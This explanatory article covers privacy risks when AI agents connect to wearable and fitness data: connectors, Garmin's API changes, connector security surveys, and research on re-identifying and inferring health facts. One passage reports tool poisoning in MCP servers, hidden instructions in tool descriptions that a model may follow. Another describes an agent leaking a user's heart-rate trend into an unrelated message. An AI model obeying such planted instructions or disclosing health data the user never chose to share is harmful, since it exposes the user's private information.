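# Protecting personal health data when AI agents connect to wearable and fitness services

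## How does data get from a watch or ring to an AI agent?

Smartwatches, rings, fitness bands and their phone apps collect wearable data, which includes a person's sleep, heart rate, movement and often location. An AI agent is a language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that can also call tools to do things such as fetch a file, search a calendar or send a message while it works on a request. In 2026 the big AI companies began connecting agents to wearable data. In January OpenAI announced a health section in ChatGPT that reads data from Apple Health, according to Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026). MacRumors' *Claude AI iPhone App Can Now Connect to Apple Health* (2026) reported a similar link two weeks later. Independent programmers have written their own links to Garmin, Oura, Fitbit and other services. Each link gives more parties access to the data, and *AskWearables*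 (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) notes that most consumer wearable data falls outside HIPAA, the United States health privacy law.

TechTarget, reporting on a December 2025 survey, said 46% of US adults have a wearable, compared with 13% in 2015. Pew Research Center's *Just under half of adults under 50 have a smartwatch* (2026) reports that 37% of US adults have a smartwatch. In the survey behind Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care*, 32% of 8,000 US adults had asked an AI chatbot for health information. These figures don't measure how many people have connected a device to an AI agent.

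Much of the appeal of connecting a wearable to an AI agent is coaching. *Your recovery data, inside Claude*, the home page of a free tool that links Fitbit and Pixel watches to Claude, gives "Am I recovered enough for intervals today?" as a typical question. A watch maker's app can chart a bad week of sleep, and an agent can also compare the same data with a training plan and rearrange the week's workouts.

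### One night's sleep, step by step

An Oura ring, for example, collects heart rate, movement and temperature readings while its wearer sleeps, and stores them until the wearer opens the Oura app on a phone. Daily activity syncs in the background, but sleep data does not. The app then sends the night's data to Oura's cloud (computers that the company runs), where Oura holds a copy and its algorithms turn the raw signal into sleep stages and scores.

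That copy shows when the person went to bed and got up, their average and lowest heart rate, their breathing rate, and their heart rate variability (the variation in time between heartbeats). It also has two long strings of digits, one for movement and one for sleep stage. Each digit covers 30 seconds, so eight hours in bed produces 960 digits per string.

Another company's program gets this record through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. For example, a program can ask Oura's API for all sleep records between two dates. Oura's servers send them only if the request includes a token, a string of characters that works as a key.

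Programs usually get a token through a sign-in method called OAuth. The program sends the user to Oura's own sign-in page with a list of the kinds of data it is requesting, which OAuth calls scopes. The user logs in and agrees. Oura then sends the browser back to the program with a one-time code, and the program exchanges that code and its own secret for the token. The program therefore never handles the password, and the user can cancel the token later without changing the password.

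Each company decides how narrow its scopes are. Google's Health API has a read-only scope for sleep alone. Oura has eight scopes, and the one called "daily" covers summaries of sleep, activity and readiness together. None of the eight limits dates, so an app that can fetch last night's data can also fetch data from earlier nights. Oura advises developers to request a user's history once, at first connection, and only updates after that. According to Anthropic, which makes Claude, when the software Claude connects to does not state which scopes it needs, Claude uses a published list that may be broader than necessary.

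The program that holds the token here is a connector, which lets an AI agent fetch data from a service such as Oura or Apple Health. Some connectors only pass data along, while others keep a copy. Marrow Health, an iPhone app with a companion program for the user's computer, keeps a database of the user's Apple Health records on that computer so that an agent can query them at any time.

Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for the way AI applications call outside tools and data sources. The project that runs it, Model Context Protocol (2026), counts close to half a billion downloads a month of its developer kits, for tools of every sort. Under MCP the AI application first gets a list of tools from each connector, with a description of each one, and gives the list to the model. When the model picks a tool, the application sends the call. Marrow's connector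 has a tool named `sleep_log`, and a call for seven nights looks roughly like this:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "sleep_log", "arguments": {"days": 7}}}
```

The reply, with invented figures and only the first night written out:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "result": {"content": [{"type": "text",
 "text": "Nov 28: bed 23:12, woke 06:48, asleep 6 h 51 min
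          (deep 74 min, REM 88 min, light 249 min); Nov 27: ..."}]}}
```

The user asked only how the week's sleep had been, and the model chose the tool and the number of days.

The application then adds the reply to the model's context, which is all the text and data the model can use when it answers, including the question, earlier messages and results from other tools. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude run on their companies' computers, so at this step the seven nights of data reach OpenAI or Anthropic. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* limits MCP to the exchange itself and leaves the handling of the data afterward to the AI application.

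The last step is storing the conversation. Anthropic logs the parameters and response of each tool call, so its logs contain the sleep records as well as the model's remarks about them. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, can use the same connectors. It also saves a plain-text transcript of each session to the user's disk and keeps it for 30 days by default.

OpenAI promises in *Health in ChatGPT* to delete synced data within 30 days after a user disconnects Apple Health, but any data already in a conversation stays until the user deletes that conversation. Data from one night's sleep may be stored by Oura, by the connector, and in two places at the AI company (the synced data and the conversation), and each copy has to be deleted separately.

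### Five routes

The path through Oura's API is one of five, and the others pass through different hands.

The simplest method is to export a file from an app and upload it to a chat, which needs no connector. Fortune noted that some ChatGPT users were already uploading blood test results and medical scans when OpenAI announced its health feature. This method involves no intermediary company between the user and the AI company, and no token that could be stolen. But the file contains whatever the app's export function includes, so a user who wants to share only one night's data has to delete the rest by hand.

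A second route runs through the phone's health store. Apple Health on iPhones and Health Connect on Android let apps from different makers pool their readings, and the user decides which apps may read which categories. With ChatGPT's health feature, the owner of a Garmin watch or an Oura ring sets the maker's app to share with the store and then lets ChatGPT read the store. Scores that a maker computes by its own formula may not transfer. The store is on the phone, but OpenAI syncs a copy of the data to its own systems. The Android version is recent; Schwartz (2026) reported it on 24 November in *ChatGPT Health has finally arrived on Android*.

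The third route is the maker's official API, which uses OAuth. The connector's author has to register with the maker, which gives the maker some control over who gets access. Oura, for example, limits a newly registered application to ten users until Oura approves it.

Many fitness and health apps avoid building a separate link to every device maker by using an aggregator, a company that collects data from many makers and passes it on through one interface. The user still signs in on the device maker's page. With Loop Health, for example, Oura's page then sends the user back to an address on Loop Health's server, and the app gets its data from there. The aggregator therefore also has access to the user's record, though the user may never have noticed its name. An aggregator's defaults can also widen access. Point's *API Oura* recommends that app developers select only the scopes they need,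 but if a developer names none, Point requests all of them.

The fifth route is the unofficial connector, made without the device maker's approval and often working by signing in as the user. Glama's *Garmin MCP* describes one. The connector prompts for the user's Garmin email and password on the user's own computer, signs in to Garmin Connect with them and keeps the resulting tokens in a local file. It does not store the password, but it does handle it, and OAuth is designed to keep passwords away from third-party programs. The connector returns summaries by default, and the user can switch it to raw data. Its author warns that it can break whenever Garmin changes its private sign-in system.

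### What "local" means

Some of these connectors run on the user's own computer and others on a server that somebody else operates. The location determines where the token is stored and who holds any database the connector builds. For a remote connector, Anthropic stores the token and deletes it when the user disconnects. A desktop extension runs on the user's machine, and its credentials stay there. Marrow has a free version, where the user runs the database, and a paid version, where Marrow runs it.

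*Your recovery data, inside Claude* takes a middle approach, asking each user to set up a private copy of the connector in an account at Cloudflare, a company that rents out server space. The project's developers never receive the data, but it still travels from Google to Cloudflare to Anthropic, although the project tells users that their data "never touches anyone else's servers."

Health data can leave the user's machine even when the connector runs locally. Marrow describes its free version with the words "Data flows phone → your machine, full stop," which is fair for the connector alone. Once the user connects it to Claude, however, every reply to a tool call goes into the context of a model that runs on Anthropic's computers. Similarly, the Garmin connector's promise that tokens never leave the machine doesn't cover sleep records, which do leave. Anthropic's *How Claude Science works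 with your data*, which covers a different product, explains that datasets stay on the customer's own infrastructure "apart from what Claude reads into the conversation." To keep the fetched records on their own machine, the user would have to run the model there too, and Oura would still have its copy.

### Exposure and leakage

Kodathala and colleagues distinguish two things that can go wrong once an agent has access. Exposure is how much personal data enters the model's context, whatever the model then does with it. Leakage is personal data appearing in the agent's output or actions where it should not.

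A user might ask an AI agent how they slept last night, and the connector might return six weeks of sleep, heart rate, workout and body weight data. The agent correctly answers that the user slept six hours and fifty-one minutes. Although no data has leaked, the exposure is large because the AI company has received six weeks of data to answer a question about one night.

Kodathala and colleagues already count this as a harm, partly because the extra data is now outside the user's control and partly because models don't reliably withhold data they have been given. The first reason may not matter to someone who trusts the AI company with everything, but the second still does. Suppose the user then asks the agent, in the same chat, to write to a running club and cancel Saturday's session. If the message mentions that the user's resting heart rate has been climbing for two weeks, the agent has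 leaked health information that the user never chose to share with the club. If the connector had returned only the one night, the agent would not have had that trend to pass on.

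## Why do people use unofficial connectors, and what do they risk?

The Garmin connector described above takes the user's email and password, although Garmin has an OAuth sign-in. A hobbyist could not get access to that sign-in in the summer of 2026 because Garmin had stopped accepting new developers. Within a year, Garmin closed its official route, blocked many of the unofficial ones and then opened a new official one.

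### Who could use Garmin's API before 2026

Garmin has restricted and reopened access to its API before. In 2014 it charged developers $5,000 for access. DC Rainmaker (2014), Ray Maker's sports-technology review site, called the fee a "get off our lawn" move that stopped most hobbyists and small companies. According to the site, Garmin's system at the time had no easy way for a user to authorise a particular app, and Garmin never really answered developers who asked for access, so it couldn't easily tell good apps from bad ones. In 2019 Garmin dropped the fee for "any developer with at least a hint of a business idea" (DC Rainmaker, 2019).

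Garmin's *Health API* supplies approved developers with all-day steps, heart rate, sleep, stress and blood oxygen data. Users log in on Garmin's own page, where, according to Garmin's *OAuth2.0 PKCE Specification*, they control which permissions the app receives. But someone who only wanted their own runs on their own computer had no business idea to offer Garmin. *Garmin personal API gives athletes their own data back* (the5krunner, 2026) explains that the only official way to get a recording without a business account was to download each activity by hand, from the website or from the watch over a cable.

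Garmin also tightened its terms for companies that already had access. In 2025 it began requiring anyone who showed Garmin data to show the Garmin name or logo too, with a deadline of 1 November, according to Validic's *Garmin Connect updates to guidelines for use of its API* (2025), a notice from an aggregator to its customers. Strava, the app where runners and cyclists share their workouts, objected publicly and sued Garmin, although the suit was about patents and Strava dropped it within weeks. By then, Strava was already telling its own developers that they would soon have to credit Garmin, according to Singletracks' *Strava signals they will comply with Garmin logo requirement by Nov 1*.

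### The freeze

CycleLytic, a small cycling analytics company, applied for access to Garmin's developer API on 2 March 2026. Garmin told it to expect an answer in two business weeks, then on 30 March changed this to "a few business weeks." On 20 May, after CycleLytic pressed, Garmin said it was working on a "significant redesign and modernisation" of its developer program, could not process requests already in the queue and could not say when it would start again. By the time *Garmin Freezes Developer API Months After Strava Lawsuit* (the5krunner, 2026) reported this in September, the application form had disappeared from Garmin's site, though existing integrations kept working.

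The explanation that emerged in October was a surge in apps written with AI. In *Garmin revamps and opens up Connect developer API program*, Holwerda (2026) reports that Garmin could not handle them all, and that half had never been used. Garmin had also been treating hobbyists' requests the same as those from large corporations. Holwerda quotes Ray Maker, who understood that Garmin was receiving as many requests in a day as it had previously received in several weeks.

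the5krunner linked the freeze to the Strava lawsuit. The timing is weak evidence for that, since the suit came in the autumn of 2025 and Garmin was still telling applicants in March that it would process them. The flood of apps is the better explanation. It comes with specific details, and it fits what Garmin did next, which was to sort developers by size and charge the large ones.

Around the same time, Garmin began using Cloudflare to refuse connections that don't look like they come from a web browser, according to a software developer on Garmin's own forum, in a thread called *TLS fingerprinting blocks third-party clients*. A server can do this because a program that opens an encrypted connection first lists the encryption methods it supports, among other settings, and the pattern differs between a browser and a script. The developer, who had wanted to let a language model read their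 records through an MCP server, reported that the change had broken most of the existing MCP servers for Garmin data.

In the replies, one person said they had built a tool that combined data from their hikes and rides with analysis by Claude, and had found it highly motivating. Another wrote software for their own use to add features that Garmin lacked, and wanted only a personal API key, however strict the limit on requests. Versions of "It's my data" recur throughout the replies. Several people had paid a lot for a watch and felt that the purchase included the data it recorded.

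One customer who had run into both the block and the frozen application form alleged in the same thread that Garmin was protecting Garmin Connect+, its $7-a-month subscription. This claim is also inferred from timing, and Garmin's decision in October to give individuals free access counts against it. In another forum post, titled *Plea*, a Connect+ customer suggested that Garmin sell an official MCP connection as part of the subscription, and complained that the only option was an outside intermediary.

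Whatever Garmin's motives, the freeze and the block together were bad for privacy. Programmers who couldn't register had no legitimate way to use OAuth, so anyone who still wanted an agent to read their sleep data had to find a connector that signed in as them and got around the block.

### The October cut-offs

Garmin then updated its terms to stop developers from sharing users' data with any service it has not approved in writing, according to *Garmin cuts off INTERVALS and other third-party apps* (the5krunner, 2026). Intervals.icu, a popular training-analysis site, receives Garmin data through the official API and has its own API, which many smaller apps use. One of them was Intervals Pro, an AI coaching app that had 3,600 athletes by its own count. Its owner, Max Revitt, said "That's not a battle I'm willing to fight" and closed the app on 12 October, before the data disappeared.

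An earlier version of Garmin's developer agreement, from when access was still free, already barred developers from building an API that supplies users' data to platforms Garmin had not approved in writing. Yet Intervals.icu ran such an API for years, so Garmin probably changed its enforcement in October more than the rule itself.

Garmin's position has a real privacy argument behind it. The Intervals.icu (2025) API terms granted a perpetual licence to use the API "for any lawful purpose, including commercial use," and allowed developers to redistribute what they derived from it. The main condition was crediting Garmin. A runner who connected a watch to Intervals.icu and then authorised a small coaching app had therefore shared their record with a company Garmin had never checked. Notebookcheck's *Garmin dreht Datenhahn zu*, a German report on the closure, also calls passing data onward questionable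 from a data protection standpoint, and adds that the ban need not be a manoeuvre to push developers out.

However, the athletes using Intervals Pro had chosen it. A rule meant purely to protect them could have required their new consent at each step. Garmin instead required its own approval, which also gives it power over competitors. Athletes can still download their files by hand and upload them wherever they like, so the rule mostly makes sharing less convenient.

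On a plain reading, the same clause applies to a connector that passes data from the official API to Claude or ChatGPT. The connector would be supplying users' data to a third-party platform, so it would need Garmin's written approval.

### What the makers' terms allow AI to do

Strava had gone further in November 2024, when it told users that it would prohibit third parties from using data from its API "in artificial intelligence models or other similar applications," according to a notice reproduced in a TrainerRoad forum thread, *Strava API Agreement Update*. That wording covers more than training. If an agent fetches a ride from Strava's API and comments on it, a model has used the data, even though it wasn't trained on it.

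Strava, however, defended the change as a limit on training. In the statement carried by the5krunner's *Strava issues Clarification* (2024), it argued that outside developers might not be careful enough when they train models, and that a ban was best for users. It added that its terms had already disallowed training and that it was only making this more explicit. A developer might think from this explanation that coaching a user with their own data is fine, but would think from the notice that it is forbidden.

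Users reacted badly to Strava's new rules. TechRadar's *Strava could soon stop working with some of your third-party apps* reported that the rules also stopped third-party platforms from showing coaches their athletes' synced data, an ordinary use unrelated to AI. One TrainerRoad user thought Strava was claiming the data as its own and suggested that athletes connect their apps straight to Garmin or Wahoo instead, though that advice works less well for Garmin owners after October 2026.

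Garmin's older agreement doesn't mention AI in its list of prohibited uses. Its controls work through approval and attribution. Garmin's brand guidelines require commercial products that pass Garmin data beyond their own app, including through an API, to keep the attribution with the data. That protects Garmin's brand but does little for the people whose data is shared. The agreement's ban on using the data to decide whether someone gets credit, insurance or a job is much more useful to them, and it applies whether or not a model makes the decision.

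### The relaunch and the personal key

Garmin reopened the program in late October 2026 with three levels of access. Garmin's own page describes them roughly as follows.

| | Personal | Starter | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it is for | A person using their own account | Developers and businesses building an app | Companies at large scale |
| Data | Activity, health, women's health | The same, plus courses and training plans | The same as Starter, plus golf |
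| How data moves | The user's program requests it | Garmin sends it | Garmin sends it, or notifies the app, which then requests it |
| Past data | Not specified | Not included | One month or more |
| Users | One | Limited | Unlimited |

Holwerda says charges begin at a thousand users. On its page, Garmin says only that Starter has limited capacity and that it tailors Enterprise terms to each customer. Ray Maker worried that charging at all would set a dangerous precedent for the industry, but he also wrote that, given the flood of AI apps, "there's no good answer."

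The personal key is the important change for anyone who wants an agent to read their data. The user logs in to Garmin Connect, creates a key in a few seconds and gives it to a program. According to the5krunner, the program can then fetch every workout the person has recorded. Each workout arrives as a short summary and as a .FIT file, the watch's recording of GPS track, heart rate, cadence and power, sample by sample. Health and women's health data come as summaries only. The key is read-only, so the program cannot use it to send workouts to the watch.

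Runalyze, a training-analysis site, reported on 6 October that Garmin now strips undocumented fields from the files it delivers through its API. The missing values include Garmin's estimate of VO2 max (a measure of aerobic fitness), recovery time and a score called performance condition, all of which are still in the file that a user downloads by hand. A reply in *Garmin FIT fields not coming in*, a thread on the Intervals.icu forum, confirms the difference and adds that people also get the fuller file when they request all their data under European privacy law. Garmin has confirmed the format of the files a personal key returns but has not said whether they are complete.

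The complaint about commercial motives is strongest here, because withholding a fitness estimate does nothing for privacy when the same file includes a map of every run the person has taken from their front door.

The key is clearly better for privacy than a password because it gives read access only and the user can keep it in a program on their own computer. But it covers the account's whole history, so anyone who has it can read the locations of years of workouts, and it needs the same care as a password. A new app on the Starter level gets no history. The health-tracking company Wellness Project could not guarantee historical imports when it launched its Garmin link in November, according to *Wellness Project launches Garmin Connect integration* (Sugue, 2026). This will annoy an athlete moving years of training to a new service, but it also means that an app someone tries for a week and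 forgets never receives their previous five years of data.

Aggregators are still in dispute with Garmin, and one of them, Terra, sued the company in November, according to *Terra sues Garmin to free your data* (the5krunner, 2026). Unofficial connectors still have a market because the personal key suits people who can run a script, but most Garmin owners would rather sign in once and start asking questions on their phone.

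### Two unofficial connectors compared

The Garmin MCP server described earlier runs on the user's own computer. So does *garmin givemydata*, an open-source package that copies the data in a Garmin account into a local database. It gives an AI assistant 45 tools, one of which lets the model run any read-only query on 48 tables of data. The developer's promise that the data "stays local — nothing is sent anywhere" has the same limit as Marrow's.

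Garmin Chat Connector runs on a cloud server. Its author, Rod Trent, first tried to build a phone app but decided it made more sense to use the apps people already had. *Announcing Garmin Chat Connector* describes a public server that gives each user a private web address to paste into Claude or ChatGPT. The user enters their Garmin email and password on a setup page. In *It's Official! Garmin Chat Connector*, Trent promises that the service uses these once to get tokens and stores only the tokens, in encrypted form.

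Both designs require more trust than the official sign-in does. A password opens the whole Garmin account and can't be limited to sleep or heart rate. If the user reuses it elsewhere, it opens those accounts too. With the hosted service, the password also goes to a stranger's server. Trent may well discard it immediately, but users can't check this.

To get data from a local connector, an intruder has to break into one person's computer, where they would find that person's tokens and perhaps the database. The hosted service keeps every user's tokens together, so one successful break-in could expose everyone. Encryption would protect the tokens if the intruder copied only the stored file, but it would help much less if they controlled the running server, because the server has to decrypt a token every time it fetches someone's sleep data.

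An easier way to reach a user's data is through the private web address Trent provides, which contains the access key. He warns users not to share the address. Anyone who obtains it, for example from a screenshot or a log of web requests, can query that user's Garmin records without the password.

A careless developer creates different risks in each design. A faulty update to a local package runs with the user's permissions and can do damage on the user's machine. Somebody might notice the fault because the code is public, though few users will read it themselves. On a hosted server, a developer who turns on detailed logging to fix a bug could accidentally record passwords or health data, and users would see no sign of it.

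Hosted services can also quickly widen access to users' data. Trent added 22 tools to Garmin Chat Connector, including one that breaks down calories by meal, and existing users got them immediately without changing their setup. *22 New Garmin Data Points Just Landed in Garmin Chat Connector* lists 38 tools in 13 categories after the update. People who had connected the service to ask about their sleep had now connected their meal data too. Trent's setup instructions also recommend setting the tools to "Always allow," since Claude otherwise asks for approval at every request. Those prompts are tedious, but they are the only point at which a user sees what the agent is about to fetch.

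A change of ownership is the risk users are least likely to think about. Somebody who takes over an open-source package could publish an update that sends the data of people who install it elsewhere. Somebody who takes over a hosted service gets the server and the tokens on it, and the web addresses keep working as before. Users who agreed to trust Rod Trent would then be trusting someone else, perhaps without hearing about it.

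To end access, a user of Trent's service goes to a disconnect page and relies on the service to delete its tokens. Someone with a local connector deletes the token file and any database. Neither step cancels a copy that a thief has already taken. With the official sign-in, Garmin knows which app holds each token, and its agreement lets it suspend a developer's key at any time, which cuts off all of that app's users at once. An unofficial connector looks to Garmin like the user logging in, so Garmin has nothing specific to cancel and can only take broad measures, such as blocking every program that doesn't resemble a browser.

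Users of unofficial connectors also lose the protections in Garmin's developer agreement, which doesn't bind programmers who never signed it. The agreement forbids developers to ask for a user's Garmin login. Developers must also report a confirmed breach to Garmin within 24 hours, give users an easy way to withdraw consent, and not sell personal data without the user's lawful consent. Because the contract is between Garmin and the developer, its value to users depends on Garmin enforcing it. Garmin can at least threaten to cut off developers who break it.

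Some hosted connectors use the official route. Fitness AI Connector's *Your Garmin data, in your AI* describes a service with more than 90,000 users, who sign in on Garmin's own page, so the service never sees their passwords. Data still passes through the service on its way to the AI company, and its terms name six assistants to which it can relay data, including ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. At the user's request, it can also create workouts in the Garmin account and delete the ones it created, which Garmin's own personal key does not allow. The official sign-in makes the developer answerable to Garmin, but an official connector can still send the model as much data as an unofficial one.

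### How secure are MCP servers in general?

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li, Fallahzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed MCP servers in general, and its results give some idea of what to expect from a connector published by a hobbyist. It examined 1,899 open-source servers, mostly with automated tools, and found ordinary security vulnerabilities in 7.2% of them. Another 5.5% showed signs of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions that the model may follow. Automated scanners miss some flaws and raise false alarms about others, so these figures are rough, and a server that passed is not necessarily safe.

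Credential handling looks worse. Astrix Security (2025, *State of MCP Server Security 2025*) analysed more than 5,200 open-source servers and found that 88% need some kind of credential. More than half (53%) rely on long-lived keys that stay valid until someone replaces them, and only 8.5% use OAuth. A scanner that looks for bugs may not flag a long-lived key, so the first survey can find flaws in a small minority of servers while Astrix finds risky practices in most. Astrix sells security products for this kind of access, so it has an interest in the problem, but counting how programs are set up to receive their keys is fairly mechanical.

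Both surveys covered published source code. A hosted service may run code that no outsider has seen, and even when its code is public, a scan can't show how the operator stores tokens or who has the server password.

Neither survey gives a separate figure for connectors to health data. These connectors could be better than average if their developers take more care with records that look medical, or worse because many began as one person's side project for their own watch. It is also unknown how many people have typed a Garmin password into somebody else's server, or how many of those servers have kept it.

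## What can sleep, heart and activity data reveal about a person?

Anyone who gets a copy of a wearable record, whether an AI company, a connector's operator or a thief, can learn more from it than the readings themselves. They may be able to match a record without a name to the person it came from, which is called re-identification. They may also be able to infer facts the record doesn't list, such as a pregnancy, an illness or a home address.

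For someone who connects a watch to an AI agent, inference is usually a bigger worry than re-identification, because the AI company already knows whose account it is. Re-identification matters when copies of the data are passed on to others with the names removed. *What Clinicians Should Tell Patients About Wearable Devices and Data Privacy* (2025) warns that device makers are very likely to share or sell wearable data, and that a promise to de-identify it may reassure people more than it should.

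### Matching a record to a name

In *Feasibility of Reidentifying Individuals in Large National Physical Activity Data Sets*, Na, Yang and colleagues (2018) tested the claim, once made by device makers and fitness networks, that sharing activity data without names carried no privacy risk. They used data from 14,451 Americans who had worn a motion sensor on the hip for a national health survey. They added up each person's movement in 20-minute blocks and trained a standard machine-learning program on the data from Monday to Wednesday, labelled with record numbers. The program then had to match each person's Thursday and Friday data, without the numbers, to the right record.

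The program also had each person's age, sex, education, household income, race or ethnicity, and country of birth. With these six demographic facts and the movement data, it matched 94.9% of the 4,720 adults in the 2003–2004 survey. It matched 81.2% with the six facts alone, because few people in a group that size share all six. With movement data alone, it matched only about 6%.

Movement data helps an attacker more when the attacker knows less about the person. Using age, sex and movement data, the program matched 32% of the same adults. If their ages were spread evenly from 18 to 85, about 35 people would share each combination of age and sex, so a random guess among them would be right about 3% of the time. On that rough estimate, movement data made a correct match about ten times as likely.

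An invented example shows how step counts can single someone out. Three days at 20-minute intervals give 216 numbers. Suppose an employer has these for a woman whose name it knows, and also has nameless records of 4,720 people, hers among them. She has four habits that show on all three days:

| Habit | Share of people who have it | Other people still matching |
|---|---|---|
| Walks at 06:20 | 1 in 20 | 236 |
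| Barely moves from 09:00 to noon | 1 in 4 | 59 |
| Walks at 14:40 | 1 in 15 | 4 |
| Walks again at 21:40 | 1 in 12 | 0.3 |

If the four habits are independent, probably no one else has all of them, so the record that fits is probably hers. But habits can be related, and people don't always keep them: people who walk early may also be more likely to sit at desks, and she may skip her evening walk on Thursday. This is why movement data alone matched about 6% of the adults in the survey rather than nearly all of them. That is still about 280 people, whereas random guessing would be expected to match one.

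To re-identify someone this way, an attacker needs movement data from a named person and a de-identified dataset that includes the same person. Na and colleagues imagined an employer that collects activity data through a wellness programme and also receives de-identified medical records from a health care provider. By matching the two, the employer could learn which medical record belongs to which employee.

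An attacker may not know whether the person is in the nameless dataset. When Na and colleagues left some people out of each dataset, the program still got 90.5% right, though they expected accuracy to fall as fewer people appeared in both. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019) found that an attacker can estimate whether a match is correct. Among matches its model rated at least 95% likely to be correct, fewer than 6.7% were wrong on average. The study used demographic, survey and health data, not sensor readings.

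Later studies used much finer data. Chikwetu, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Does deidentification of data from wearable devices give us a false sense of security?*, reviewed 72 studies and found correct identification rates of typically 86–100%, sometimes from only a few seconds of recording. According to MobiHealthNews, most of these studies used brain recordings, electrocardiograms (ECGs, which trace the heart's electrical activity) or motion sensors. The review also included studies of authentication, where a system only has to confirm that people are who they claim to be. Its figures are therefore weak evidence of how identifiable a nightly sleep summary is.

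Koffman, Muschelli and Crainiceanu (2025) ran the largest recent test of identifying people by their walk, in *Walking Fingerprinting Using Wrist Accelerometry During Activities of Daily Living in NHANES*. They used three minutes of walking from each of 13,367 people, recorded at the wrist 80 times a second. When they interspersed the test seconds with the training seconds, their best model ranked the right person in the top 1% of candidates (about 130 people) 96% of the time, and first 34% of the time.

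A real attacker would more likely have to recognise someone on a different day. When Koffman and colleagues tested that, the best exact-match rate was about 5%. Using more data, 30 minutes of walking per person, raised it to 27% in a smaller group of 1,541. Identification is also harder in larger groups. With mixed days, their basic model correctly identified 78% of people in groups of 100 but about 10% in the full set.

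*Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026) is right that raw wrist motion can work like a fingerprint. It cites an earlier study, WristPrint, which re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of this data. But that figure means little unless we know how many people were possible matches.

Connectors pass on coarser data, such as Oura's 30-second movement digits. The closest test is *You Are How You Walk* (Surma, Rahman and colleagues, 2023), which used a week of step counts from 997 people in a German city, with one count every 15 seconds. Its program judged whether two different days of data came from the same person and scored an AUC of 0.78. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a random pair of days from one person above a random pair from two people, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.78 is well above chance but far from reliable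 for picking out one person.

Heart recordings can identify people too. Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025), in *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, matched ECGs from 109 people with 85% accuracy. Their program wrongly matched 15.6% of strangers to a known person and missed 12.8% of the people it should have matched. Most of the recordings came from heart patients, and an attacker needs a named ECG to start with. An average overnight heart rate contains much less detail than an ECG.

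### Routes and home addresses

It takes little analysis to find where a person lives from location data, because many routes start at the owner's front door. *Ethics of Wearable-Based Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest Detection* describes a researcher who published a map of one week of his own travel, which showed where he lived and worked.

In the best-known case from a fitness service, Strava published a world map that combined its users' recorded routes, without names. The exercise routes of military personnel stood out in remote places where few other people used the app, and in January 2018 the New York Times reported that the data could reveal military sites. Na and colleagues note that companies then began to restrict the location data they shared.

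Strava also lets users hide the part of a route near an address they choose. Hassan, Hussain and Bates worked out these hidden addresses from public posts, in an attack cited by Surma and colleagues. If an app cuts off every route at the same distance from a runner's home, the visible routes all begin on a circle around the home. Three routes that leave in different directions are enough to draw the circle, and the home is at its centre. Hiding the map altogether may not be enough, since other researchers have predicted routes from elevation profiles alone.

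An agent with Garmin's personal key can read the GPS tracks of past workouts and could probably work out the user's home address from a few of those files.

### Facts the record doesn't list

The most thorough recent test of inference comes from Google, which owns Fitbit. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data*, Narayanswamy, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SensorFM to fill gaps in more than a trillion minutes of unlabelled sensor data from five million people. They then trained simple add-ons to predict 35 facts about a person, using labelled data from 13,985 health study participants. The data came from Fitbit and Pixel watches as one-minute summaries, which are much closer to what a connector might pass on than 80 readings a second.

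| Fact about the wearer | AUC |
|---|---|
| Currently working | 0.91 |
| Smokes | 0.87 |
| Takes mental-health medication | 0.82 |
| Has Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes | 0.81 |
| Has a diabetes diagnosis | 0.76 |
| Has at least mild depression | 0.73 |
| Receives treatment for a sleep disorder | 0.65 |

SensorFM also estimated age to within 3.9 years on average. Its blood sugar estimates correlated only weakly (0.29) with a lab measure of long-term levels. The data was a much better indicator of whether someone had a job than of whether they were being treated for a sleep disorder.

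A model with a high AUC can still be wrong about many individuals. SensorFM's F1 score for smoking, which combines the share of smokers it finds with the share of flagged people who do smoke, was 0.42. If it missed as many smokers as the number of non-smokers it wrongly flagged, 58% of the people it flagged would be non-smokers. That might be accurate enough for an advertiser, but it would be a very poor basis for setting someone's insurance premium.

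A model trained on other people's data can infer personal details from someone's sensor data without a named sample from that person. Leaving out age and sex doesn't do much to prevent this. Adding demographic facts barely improved the largest SensorFM model, probably because it had already picked up much of that information from the sensor data. An attacker could therefore use an estimated age to narrow the search for a person's name, although Na and colleagues used exact ages.

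Results vary between groups of people. *Personalized health coaching via coachable health age and counterfactual wearable trajectories* (2026), published in November, tested Fitbit data on much smaller groups. It scored 0.84 for high blood pressure and 0.91 for smoking, though only about seven of the 129 people smoked. For mental-health medication, it scored 0.62, compared with SensorFM's 0.82.

A language model alone may not find these patterns. Kodathala and colleagues cite research in which language models did about as well as chance when reasoning over raw time series without training for the task. Narayanswamy and colleagues addressed this by giving SensorFM's predictions to Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote health summaries for 31 real people. Four clinicians, without knowing which version they were reading, rated these summaries above ones based only on demographics and daily wearable figures.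 Their ratings did not differ significantly when the model had the people's true health information instead of the predictions, though a study of 31 people could have missed a small difference.

An agent doesn't need to be good at reading heart data if it can call a tool that is. The tool's guess at a diagnosis then enters the agent's context, and the agent may pass it on. Leakage tests measure this kind of disclosure.

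Smart ring data can reveal ovulation and approaching labour. The review *Smart Ring in Clinical Medicine* (2025) reports that the Oura ring detected 96.4% of ovulations across 1,155 cycles, with an average error of 1.26 days, compared with 3.44 days for calendar methods. Models could also predict the start of labour to within two days when it was eight days away. Researchers in the labour studies already knew who was pregnant. Detecting an unannounced pregnancy among thousands of ring wearers is harder, and these results don't show how often it would work.

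For illness, the review cites a study of 63,153 people in which ring data flagged COVID-19 an average of 2.75 days before a test. The method detected 82% of infections but also flagged 37% of uninfected people. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 wearers were infected, there would be 82 correct alerts and about 3,660 false ones.

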